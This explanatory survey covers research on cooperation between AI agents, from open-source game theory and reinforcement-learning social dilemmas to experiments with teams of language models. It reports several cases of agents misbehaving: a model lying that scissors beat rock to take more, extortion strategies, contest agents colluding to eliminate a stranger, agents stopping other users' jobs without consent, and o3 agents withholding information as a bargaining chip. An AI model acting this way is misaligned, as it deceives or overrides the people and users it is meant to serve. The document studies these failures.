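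*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) examines whether selfish agents would learn to cooperate through small adjustments. In the model, each agent has one adjustable number. Its chance of cooperating rises with its own number and, *γ* times as strongly, with the other agent's. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma above, each agent is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and A raises its number slightly. For each unit increase in A's chance of cooperating, A loses 1, but B's chance rises by *γ* units, which is worth 2*γ* to A. Learning therefore moves towards cooperation if *γ* is above one half. In a more flexible version, agents also had to learn how strongly to respond to each other. Those that started with no response did not reliably learn to cooperate, so access to another agent's internals may not help unless agents already use it.

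### Strategies written in plain language

In practice, analysing code has been difficult. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament where programs could read each other's source code, the top three ignored that code and played randomly. Glass replaced the code with short written strategies and used a language model as the judge. In each round, one player (the dictator) either splits 60 units equally with a recipient or takes everything. The judge reads both players' strategies and decides which choice the dictator's strategy implies. The payoffs assume that extra units are worth less to a player who already has many, so the recipient gains about five times as much from an equal split as the dictator loses.

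Glass compared nine strategies, pairing each with all nine, itself included, in both roles. The winning strategy shared only with recipients that would share with it. Always sharing came eighth and always taking came last. The judge was a language model, and two others agreed with it on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions.

The judge has more influence than this agreement suggests. When two copies of the winning strategy meet, the text is consistent with both sharing and with both taking. In the proof-based version, FairBot's code and Löb's theorem determine the outcome, but here the judge determined it by choosing to share. Other judges might choose differently, and players who interpret each other's strategies themselves might disagree.

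The second- and third-placed strategies both share with ordinary cooperators and punish those who always take, but they also punish each other. One takes from players who share unconditionally, because their generosity supports the takers. The other takes from anyone who would take from an unconditional sharer. Two agents that understand each other perfectly and both want to support cooperation can therefore still conflict over how to enforce it.

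### Commitment races and threats

In Tennenholtz's game, the players submit their programs at the same time. If one of them can bind itself first, transparency can make matters worse. Suppose two companies send agents to negotiate over a patent. Each agent can insist on its company's claim or yield, and if both insist, the companies go to court:

| | B insists | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists** | −5, −5 | 2, 0 |
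| **A yields** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If A visibly binds itself to insist, B's best reply is to yield and get 0 instead of −5. Each agent therefore wants to bind itself first, and if both do so before seeing the other's choice, they go to court. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, named this problem the commitment race in 2019. Agents in such a race benefit from committing before they have thought carefully. They can even benefit from avoiding information about the other side, since an agent that learns of a commitment has a reason to yield.

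One reply is that agents can commit to conditional rules. B could submit a program that yields to programs that yield to it and insists against all others. A then gets 1 by yielding and −5 by insisting, so it gains nothing by committing to insist. But this deters A only if A expects B to use such a rule. If A has already committed to insisting, both end up in court.

Transparency also makes threats more credible. A threat is usually empty if carrying it out would hurt the agent making it, but others can believe it if they can see that the agent's program will follow through. Tennenholtz's folk theorem guarantees each agent only what it could secure if the others did their worst, which may be far less than it would get if nobody threatened it. A target can defend itself by showing its code to prove that it never gives in, which makes threatening it pointless. As in the commitment race, this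 works only if the other agent sees the target's policy before committing to its threat.

An agent may also refuse to cooperate because another agent can predict it. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer study games in which one player can pay to simulate the other. They prove that simulation can benefit both players if distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, but that in some games it leaves both worse off. Suppose A can accept or refuse a deal that pays each player 1. The deal includes a guessing game in which A picks heads or tails, B guesses, and the loser pays the winner 2. If B cannot predict A, each gets 1 on average. If B can predict A perfectly at no cost, A would get −1 by accepting, so A refuses and both get 0. B would do better if it could prove that it will not simulate A, for instance by showing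 its own code.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022), Oesterheld and Conitzer ask how principals can achieve one when they don't know how their agents will play. They call an improvement safe if no principal can end up worse off than under the original instructions, whatever the agents would have done.

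In the patent dispute, the companies could agree in advance that if both agents insist, they will use an arbitrator, which costs each company 1, instead of going to court, which costs each 5. They also tell their agents to negotiate as if insisting could still lead to court, so the agents make the same choices as before. If either agent yields, the outcome is the same as it would have been without the agreement. If both insist, each company gets −1 instead of −5. Neither company has to estimate how likely it is that both agents will insist.

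The instruction to negotiate as before is essential. Suppose the agents play the equilibrium in which both randomise. When a clash costs 5, each agent insists one time in six, and each company gets about 0.83 on average. If the agents took the lower cost into account, each would insist half the time and the average would fall to 0.50, leaving both companies worse off. If the agents follow the instruction, each still insists one time in six, and the average rises to about 0.94.

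But each company would gain by secretly telling its own agent to take the lower cost into account and insist more often, so the agreement is safe only if both companies can check the instructions the agents actually follow.

### Can agents check what they are shown?

The most capable AI agents are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on an enormous number of learned parameters. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that other agents cannot make sense of these parameters. Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large network. Oesterheld also questions how many practical programs anyone can prove things about. Filan suggests treating the proofs as a stand-in for well-founded beliefs about another agent, but nobody has shown that Löb's theorem has an equivalent for such beliefs.

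Agents can avoid this problem by acting through ordinary code. Lin and colleagues use language models to write and interpret such code, as do Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. Simulating an agent also avoids the need to understand its network, but it requires a working copy, which a company may not want to give to a rival. The copy must also behave as the real agent would, so it must not be able to tell that it is in a simulation.

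Reading an agent's code helps only if the agent actually runs that code. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to see or alter. It can produce cryptographic evidence of which program is running inside it, a process called remote attestation. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) reports that this protection slows language models by no more than 7% on recent Nvidia chips. But researchers have broken into such environments, for example by measuring how long operations take. Attestation can also confirm that a particular neural network is running without showing what it will do, and it does not stop the agent's principal from defecting by other means.

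The same hardware could help agents that fail to agree because they keep information from each other. Someone buying information wants to inspect it before paying, but no longer needs to pay after seeing it. Schlegel and Sun propose that the buyer's agent inspect the information inside a trusted execution environment, which erases what the agent learned if there is no sale. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), study programs that reveal private information only if the other side's program meets certain conditions. For example, two rivals could each disclose their strength only if the other does the same and does not use the information to demand more. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem that gives conditions under which agents with private information can use such programs to reach efficient outcomes without a mediator.

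## Experiments with agents trained by reinforcement learning

A program trained by reinforcement learning starts by acting more or less at random. It receives a numerical reward for its actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned more. Game theory shows which outcomes are stable for selfish agents, and researchers use these programs to see which of those outcomes such agents reach by trial and error.

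### Why independent learners end up defecting

Suppose A and B repeatedly play the earlier prisoner's dilemma (each scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; a lone defector scores 3 and its partner 0). At the start of training, B cooperates about half the time whatever A does. A then averages 1 per round by cooperating and 2 by defecting, so A learns to defect, and B learns to defect for the same reason. A would do better by cooperating if B reciprocated, as tit for tat does, but B gains nothing by learning to reciprocate while A ignores B's moves. Once both nearly always defect, an agent that tries cooperating usually scores 0 instead of 1, and its partner doesn't cooperate in return.

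Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, ran this experiment 50 times with every payoff lowered by 3, which does not change the incentives. On the scale above, the learners averaged 1.02 per round. Each round counted 0.96 times as much as the one before, far above the one half required for grim trigger to sustain cooperation, so cooperation was a possible equilibrium, but the learners did not reach it. Foerster and colleagues attribute the failure to each agent treating the other as a fixed part of its surroundings and ignoring how its own behaviour affects what the other will learn.

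### Gathering and Wolfpack

In a game defined by a table of payoffs, an agent cooperates by choosing a single move. In other settings, cooperating or defecting can take many steps, so agents have to learn how to do each as well as which to choose. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) built two video-game worlds to study this in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They call a game a sequential social dilemma if cooperation and defection are patterns of behaviour and the average rewards from those patterns form a social dilemma.

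In the game Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 each, which grow back after a delay. A player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. Hitting the rival earns nothing itself, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself. After 40 million training steps, agents fired often if apples grew back slowly or rivals were removed for a long time, and less often when apples were plentiful. Leibo and colleagues then matched aggressive agents with peaceful ones and recorded what each earned. When the results formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma.

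In Wolfpack, two wolves chase one prey, and a capture pays more if both are close by. The wolves hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger or when they could be further apart and still earn it. Depending on these settings, the rewards formed a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a game of chicken (in which each player does worst if both defect).

Researchers set the rewards and can retrain the agents with one number changed, so they can be confident about cause and effect within each game. But an effect in one game may be reversed in another. Agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that defecting is harder to learn in Gathering, because aiming at a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, while cooperating is harder to learn in Wolfpack, because hunting as a pair takes more skill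 than hunting alone.

Patience did not help either. Agents that cared more about the future defected more in both of these games, although in the theory of repeated games such agents find it easier to sustain cooperation. In Gathering, the likely reason is that removing a rival benefits an agent only later, when it can collect apples in the rival's absence. Patience can therefore make agents more aggressive if they have not learned to reciprocate.

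### Learning that shapes the other agent

Foerster and colleagues changed the learning rule so that each agent takes account of the other's next step of learning. Let *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ be the adjustable numbers that determine how A and B behave, and let *V*₁ and *V*₂ be their expected total rewards. The symbol ∇₁ stands for the effect of a small change in A's numbers, and ∇₂ for the effect of a small change in B's. A updates its numbers as follows:

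*θ*₁ ← *θ*₁ + *α* ∇₁*V*₁ + *αη* (∇₂*V*₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂*V*₂

The first added term is ordinary learning, in which A moves in the direction that raises its own reward if B stays as it is. In the second, ∇₁∇₂*V*₂ measures how a change in A would alter the direction in which B learns, and ∇₂*V*₁ measures how a change in B would affect A's reward. The constants *α* and *η* are the two agents' step sizes.

If A becomes slightly more likely to cooperate after B has cooperated, B gains a little more from cooperating. B's next learning step then makes it more likely to cooperate, which benefits A. The second term therefore pushes A towards reciprocity before B has changed.

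Two agents using this rule averaged 1.94 per round, close to the 2 of full cooperation. They played tit for tat with a probability of 81%, against 21% for independent learners. When the agents had to estimate the terms from samples of play, the average fell to 1.83. Foerster and colleagues also paired the two kinds of learner, with these average rewards, A's first:

| | B learns independently | B shapes A's learning |
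|---|---|---|
| **A learns independently** | 1.01, 1.01 | 1.46, 1.72 |
| **A shapes B's learning** | 1.72, 1.46 | 1.96, 1.96 |

A earns more by shaping, no matter which rule B uses, and both earn most if both shape. Choosing between these two learning rules is therefore not a social dilemma, although the game the agents are learning to play is one. A more elaborate learner that anticipated the other agent's shaping did worse against a shaping agent, earning 1.83, so there was no sign of an arms race.

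The rule requires A to know B's parameters. In a harder test, two players collected red and blue coins. Any coin earned the player who took it 1 point, but if it was the other player's colour, the other player lost 2 points. Independent learners took coins of either colour. Agents with access to each other's parameters took their own colour about 80% of the time, and agents that had to infer them from behaviour did so about 60% of the time.

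*COLA* (2022) points out that the rule assumes the other agent is an independent learner. This is false when both agents use the rule, so each tries to shape the other without allowing for being shaped itself. The computation required also grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules out using the method for language models with billions of them.

### Letting learners sign contracts

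Contracts can change the game without changing how agents learn. In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), an early version of the work by Haupt and colleagues, agents can agree on a contract before they play. The theory assumes that agents know what would happen under each contract, but a learning agent can't judge an offer until it has some experience of how everyone behaves under the contract. The researchers therefore trained the agents under randomly chosen contracts first, and only then let them learn which ones to propose and accept.

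The researchers tested the method in five games, with groups of two, four and eight agents, and found that contracts raised the group's total reward above what selfish learners earned without them. They had designed the range of possible contracts for each game, and the software enforced every payment. The agents only had to find good terms within that range, which is easier than working out what a contract should cover or getting someone to honour it.

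### Partners the agents have never met

Agents with identical goals have no reason to defect, but they can still fail to coordinate if they were trained in separate groups. Each group settles on its own conventions by chance, so agents from different groups can clash like drivers used to different sides of the road. The more conventions a task allows, the less likely it is that agents from different groups will share one. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) warns that researchers can mistake overfitting to training partners for progress, because scores keep rising as long as agents meet only those partners.

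Melting Pot is a set of games that tests trained agents in worlds they know from training, but with players they have never encountered. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes the first version, which had about 85 test scenarios. The trained agents are the majority in some scenarios and a minority of visitors in others.

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 competition that used four of these games, with 7 to 16 players each. More than 600 people took part, and 23 teams entered the final round, which tested their agents in 51 unseen scenarios. Eight teams beat the best earlier method.

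The winning team wrote rules by hand for each game instead of training its agents, and the rules included a way to tell its own agents from strangers. Many high-scoring entries did well at the strangers' expense. In one recorded game, two agents from the same team eliminated the only stranger and then shared the territory, which is collusion in the sense used above. Trivedi and colleagues had defined cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals in ways that also promote everyone's welfare, but they ranked each team only by what its own agents earned. They concluded that future contests should also measure what happens to the other players.

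The average score also hid large differences between games. The top two teams did very well in a few and badly in others. When Trivedi and colleagues estimated the separate abilities of eight entries, the overall winner came last on the prisoner's dilemma. A high score in a varied set of tests is therefore weak evidence that an agent is generally cooperative. The successor contest, described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), used agents built on language models instead.

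### Training language models to cooperate

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning can lead language models to defect, as it does agents that start from nothing, even though language models bring habits from human text and earlier training. They trained models from several families with ordinary reinforcement learning on three two-player games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the moves renamed A and B so that the models would not recognise the game, every model initially did better than mutual defection but drifted towards it.

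In each round of their most demanding game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and coins are worth 10 apiece to the player with the winning hand and 1 apiece to the other. The players exchange one message each and then simultaneously state how many coins they want. If both ask for all ten, they get five each, worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5 per player. If the player with the winning hand gets all the coins, the average is 50. Models trained in the ordinary way told the truth about their hands and then asked for all ten coins.

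Rewarding each agent for the total that both earn solves this problem but makes the agent easy to exploit. Piche and colleagues therefore adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which keeps each agent selfish. An action's advantage is how much more it earns than the agent would expect on average. Ordinary training reinforces actions with a positive advantage for the agent. Advantage Alignment adds a term that multiplies the partner's advantage from the current action by the agent's own recent advantages. If the agent has been doing well, this reinforces actions that help the partner, and if it has been doing badly, it reinforces actions that hurt the partner. The average rewards in Trust-and-Split were:

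| Training | With a copy of itself | Against a greedy agent | What the greedy agent got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Total reward | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Advantage Alignment trades some of the gains from cooperation for much better protection. In the prisoner's dilemma, it averaged 2.96 per round. Without its extra term, it averaged 1.0, the payoff from mutual defection. But two of its eight training runs still ended in greedy play, so it is not reliable. Training also requires access to the partner's rewards, which a rival company would be unlikely to share, though the finished agent does not need them.

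The method is most useful against agents trained specifically to exploit it. Piche and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters against a fixed copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to reason only briefly. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to take more than its share, sometimes by insisting that scissors beat rock. When they trained the same small model against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, it learned to cooperate, because no other strategy gave it a higher reward.

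### Working out a partner's strategy during play

The methods of Foerster and Piche build the other agent's interests or learning into the training rule. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can be enough to produce cooperation if agents meet a varied enough set of partners.

Researchers trained small neural networks on prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple programs that chose their moves with random probabilities based on the last round. The agents had to work out which kind of partner they faced from its moves. The learners came to cooperate with each other under two learning methods. They fell back into mutual defection if the researchers removed the simple programs or told each agent at the start which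 kind of partner it faced.

It seems odd that more information should destroy cooperation. Weis and colleagues explain it in steps, each of which they tested separately:

1. An agent that meets many kinds of partner learns to identify each one during the game and adapt to it.
2. This makes it open to extortion. A second agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learned to reward it just enough to keep it cooperating while taking the larger share.
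3. When two extorters train together, each pushes the other to cooperate more, and both end up cooperating.

An agent that already knows its partner's identity does not need to adapt during play, so the partner has no adaptation to influence. The identity label also identifies the partner only as a learner and does not indicate what it will do.

The third step was less reliable than the first two. With one of the two learning methods, pairs of extorters moved towards cooperation but then, in some runs, collapsed into defection. Training against varied partners also helped in one of Piche and colleagues' games, where agents bargained over hats, books and balls. When the agents stopped training against saved earlier versions of themselves, their average reward fell from about 111 to 83, roughly what greedy agents earn.

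Weis and colleagues expect their result to extend to large language models, which already adapt to their input and are trained on varied material. However, they tested it only on small networks playing one game. The language models in Piche and colleagues' study became greedy under ordinary training, although those models had not faced a comparable mix of partners.

### Training on one game and testing on another

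An agent that cooperates in the game it trained on may have learned to cooperate in general, or only which moves to make in that game. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) tested whether strategies learned in one game carry over to others. The researchers trained Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using rewards that represent moral principles. A utilitarian reward counts both players' payoffs, while a deontological reward penalises defecting against a partner that has just cooperated. The paper found that this training could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and that some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games.

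The principle an agent follows affects how easily others can exploit it. An agent that maximises the total payoff should cooperate even with an agent that always defects, and Piche and colleagues found this weakness in their agents trained on total reward. An agent that follows a rule against betraying cooperators can still retaliate against defectors.

*MoralReason* (2025) argues that the new games were too similar to the training game to prove that the model had learned a general principle. This objection is strong because in all of the games the model chooses between two moves and receives a reward set by a small table. None of these experiments tests whether a general-purpose assistant trained on such games would behave differently when negotiating a purchase or sharing a computer with other agents.

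Even the training method may not transfer from one model to another. Piche and colleagues succeeded with Advantage Alignment only on models from the Qwen 2.5 family. When they applied the same settings to Olmo 3, another model with 7 billion parameters, all three runs broke down after roughly 400 training steps and the model began to produce malformed text.

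## Experiments on agents whose goals are compatible

Researchers also give groups of released language models work to do together, without further training. The agents may share one goal, or each may serve a different user whose wishes leave room for compromise. Nobody tells them to compete, yet the group often does worse than one agent working alone.

### Teams against single agents

A team usually uses more computing power than a single agent, so a fair comparison must give both the same amount. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes a study that did this with four models and five kinds of team, on questions that take several steps of reasoning. The single agent was almost always at least as good. The researchers attribute this to some information being lost each time one agent hands work to another. Teams did better when the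 researchers had garbled much of the input, because splitting up the text helped them filter out the noise. Lin (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 alone and in six multi-agent set-ups on ten benchmarks. At most one set-up beat the single agent on average, and the other five scored 2.6 to 11.3 points lower.

Finding security flaws in software should suit a team better, because an agent that misses a flaw does not spoil anyone else's work. Anthropic gave 45 agents a virtual machine each, a shared forum, and the same instruction to look for flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. The group, running on Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). Independent agents, each assigned its own section of code, found 21 flaws using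 6.5 million tokens.

The group found about 10 flaws per million tokens and the independent agents about 3, but the two searches covered different code. The independent agents had to stay within the projects' core code, and about half of the flaws the group found were outside it. In the core code alone, the group found about 5 per million, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate. The group's agents could choose where to search as well as talk to each other, so the experiment does not show how much the talking contributed. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, which is a reason to use both methods. Anderson thinks real attackers probably benefit more from coordination than this test suggests.

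Building one program together is harder, because each agent's changes can break another's. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Agents changed the game through pull requests, which are proposed edits that take effect once merged into the shared version. All the games were bad, but the five models coordinated in different ways. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few, because the edits often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5's agents merged most of their requests while also working on each other's code. A high merge rate can therefore mean that agents work well together or that they hardly work together at all.

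### Nobody sets the priorities

Agents that serve different users have no common task to organise them. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams in which every user has a separate agent with a single agent that serves everyone. They used five recent models and 77 scenarios in four settings:

- **Budget:** 4 to 16 researchers want to run jobs overnight on a shared allowance of tokens that is too small for all of them.
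- **Merge queue:** four users each want a fix merged before a software release, and there isn't time for all four.
- **Clinic:** urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic, so an agent has to move a routine patient and rebook them.
- **Group order:** 4 to 16 users share a food order, a restaurant reservation or a trip, and one of them makes a particular request, such as having only a side dish.

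The users' wishes conflict slightly in each setting, but a sensible compromise exists. The table below shows the results for two Claude models when separate agents could message each other. The first two rows give the share of the best achievable value, and the third gives the share of urgent patients booked in time whose displaced patient also got a new appointment.

| | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
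|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In group orders, a single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team did.

Much of the loss in the budget setting came from agents that did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. This looks like the diffusion of responsibility that Srinivasan and colleagues found in teams working for one principal. Larger teams also spent more of the budget on jobs they never finished.

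Paliskara and colleagues then added a leader, an extra agent that directed the others and had no jobs of its own. Every version of the leader improved the team's score at every size. When the leader was told to rank jobs by value, teams of 4 and 8 beat the single agent, but teams of 16 did not. In the merge queue, separate agents had merged only 19 to 49% of pairs of fixes in order of value, compared with 97% or more for the single agent. A team with a leader reached 97% of the best achievable value, but Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's priorities did about as well without a leader.

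A leader therefore seems to help by setting priorities, and does little for a group with a different problem. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, neither naming one agent as chief executive nor assigning roles made much difference. In group orders, letting only one agent check out worked about as well as running the same episode again. In many shared workspaces, there is also nobody with the authority to appoint a leader or rank one user's work above another's.

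The scores don't measure how agents treat each other's users. In the budget setting, teams running on GPT or Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode. Sonnet 5 teams did so 0.59 times per episode, and Opus 5 teams never did. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than other episodes of the same scenario, so a developer who trained agents on the group's total score could teach them to override other people.

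### Knowledge that does not reach the decision

A group can also fail because the agent that knows something important doesn't persuade the others. Anthropic tested this by having groups of four agents discuss a decision, such as whom to hire, and then vote between two options. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but individual agents also held facts that no one else had, and these showed that the other option was better. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 voted for the better option in about 85% of 400 discussions. Groups running on the other models did so in only 17 to 36%, which is worse than the 50% expected from choosing at random.

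Making agents trust one another more would not be a safe remedy. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent made decisions based on reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent was not warned, but the reports overlapped enough for it to notice contradictions. As this rate increased, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Agents need to judge whom to trust in each case, because an agent that believes every lone dissenter will do well in the discussions but badly with the scouts.

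Paliskara and colleagues varied how information arrived at the clinic. In some scenarios, all the facts that made a patient's case urgent came in one phone call. In others, they were spread over two to five calls, which could come from a relative, for example, and which different agents might answer. With GPT-5.6-sol, separate agents scored 4 points lower than a single agent when the facts came in one call (92.8% against 96.8%) and 36 points lower when they were spread over several (56.9% against 92.6%).

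Opus 5 had a different problem. Its teams were 12 points behind when the facts were together and 14 points behind when the facts were scattered. In the scattered scenarios, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end for 80% of the patients the teams missed. The agents often booked these patients for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Opus 5 teams that could only read shared patient notes succeeded 81% of the time, against 69.5% for teams that could also message each other.

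The remedy was to tell every agent to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. This raised Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3% and Sonnet 5 teams from 65.3% to 91.8%, above the single agents. The single agents didn't get these instructions, so the result doesn't show that a team is better than a single agent given the same ones.

In group orders, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the user's request, but in a third to a half of cases it ordered before the message appeared in the text it was working from. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then honoured the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% when they reran the episodes unchanged. The failures were therefore partly due to the software that delivered the messages, and fixing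 it helped more than house rules telling agents not to override each other or check out early.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

None of these experiments shows whether agents that fail to help are unable or unwilling to do so. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) uses a game designed to separate the two. Ten copies of a model each have two tasks at a time, and each task requires four of the hundred pieces of information spread among the group. A public directory lists who holds each piece. Agents can send unlimited messages and keep a copy of any piece they share. Sharing neither earns nor costs the sender anything, but every agent is instructed to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

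The best policy is to ask for whatever is missing, send whatever others ask for, and submit finished tasks. A simple program that did this completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Yadav and colleagues ran eight models normally, then with software making all the requests, and then with software answering them. These are some of the results, as percentages of the simple program's score:

| | Normal play | Software makes requests | Software answers requests |
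|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information readily but was poor at asking for what it needed. OpenAI's o3 was good at asking but did not share readily. It reached 95% once software answered its requests, so it could evidently ask for information and submit tasks. Yadav and colleagues therefore conclude that its agents were withholding information. The agents' private notes support this conclusion, since about 39% contained language about withholding or bargaining, and one called a piece of information a great bargaining chip. The notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained no such language.

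The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling to cooperate is weaker, although Yadav and colleagues put it in the same group. Its score fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests, which unwillingness alone would not explain. Its agents still answered about 77% of requests in that condition, but they failed to submit 39% of the tasks for which they had all the information. Only 0.1% of its notes mentioned withholding or bargaining. The stream of automatic requests may have confused the agents or distracted them from their own tasks.

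A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece shared nearly tripled o3's output. Unlike payments in a contract between agents, this bonus comes from outside the group. Spelling out the best policy in three short steps raised o3's output by 83% and doubled GPT-5-mini's. GPT-5-mini gained more from these instructions than from the bonus, although its main problem was supposed to be unwillingness, so the more effective remedy did not match the supposed cause. Hiding the other agents' earnings helped most models, perhaps because it made the game seem less competitive, but it lowered Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15%.

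### Agents that all do the same thing

Copies of one model in similar situations tend to make the same choice, even when they have many options. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to make something impressive, over half built either a compiler or a ray tracer, a program that draws realistic images by following rays of light. The agents could have talked to each other and chosen different projects. Those with similar projects ran into similar problems.

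This is harmless when the choice is a name, but it can cause problems when agents share a limited resource. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that sent requests for a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. A more varied group would not necessarily have avoided this, because an agent that sent fewer requests would probably have got fewer jobs through. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on rules, but notes that this depends on how readily the model collaborates.

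In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) studied shared habits on a larger scale by simulating a lakeside district in Pokhara, Nepal, where 100 agents worked, shopped and ran businesses. With twelve times as many tourists, businesses took in 4.6 times as much money, but total wages were only 3% higher, which could easily be chance. Owners changed about 0.3% of prices, whether tourists were few or many. The researchers also gave 20 randomly chosen agents 5,000 rupees each. Thirteen simulated days later, those agents still had 97% of the money, whereas people typically spend 20 to 50% of a windfall.

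It is debatable whether this is a failure to cooperate. An owner who keeps the extra revenue may be acting in their own best interest, and Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the prices to be slow to change. Agents used the tool for setting prices about 18 times in a run of about 28,000 actions. Invitations to talk failed 97% of the time, mostly because the designers had limited the number of conversations. The agents contributed to the failures by continuing to send invitations even though they received the same plain error message thousands of times.

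The length of the experiment mattered too. After two weeks, only 21% of the town's agents had moved from one fifth of the wealth ranking to another, which makes the ranking look almost fixed. After twelve weeks, 45% had. Most simulations of this kind last a week or two, so they can miss slow changes.

### Newer models and mixed teams

Newer models avoid some of these failures better. Mythos 5 was much better than its predecessors at using hidden facts, and Sonnet 5 could share code without leaving many edits unmerged. But progress on one problem does not carry over to the rest. In the budget setting, Sonnet 5's teams achieved only 12% of the possible value, and most agents in its larger teams never acted. Opus 5's teams achieved less than half as much as a single Opus 5 agent.

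Yadav and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its group's output, but they tested only eight models, all from 2025. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science*, tested 41 models with up to 70 billion parameters in six economic games and found that larger models cooperated more. The effect was small. On a scale where 0 is the best outcome for the group and 1 is the selfish equilibrium, a model ten times larger played 0.05 to 0.06 closer to 0. An effect of that size would be hard to detect among eight models, so the two findings are compatible.

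The kind of game affected the results far more than size did. In one game, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so nobody gains by slacking if all the others work hard. The models came close to the best outcome in 64% of runs of this game, but in only 0.5% of runs of a game where each player gains by taking more from a common pool. Kumar and colleagues also had teams of the same models analyse data and write scientific reports. Models that took more from a shared pool in a team-production game wrote less accurate, less complete and lower-quality reports, even after adjusting for benchmark scores. Companies could therefore use such games as a quick check before deploying a team, although a correlation across models does not show that making a model more cooperative would improve its reports.

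Tests on small or older models are weak evidence about the best current ones. In *AgentWorld*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 3 to 20 agents with different roles work together in an online role-playing game. They tested four models (Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1), none of which was its developer's strongest. The best of the four completed 52% of the tasks.

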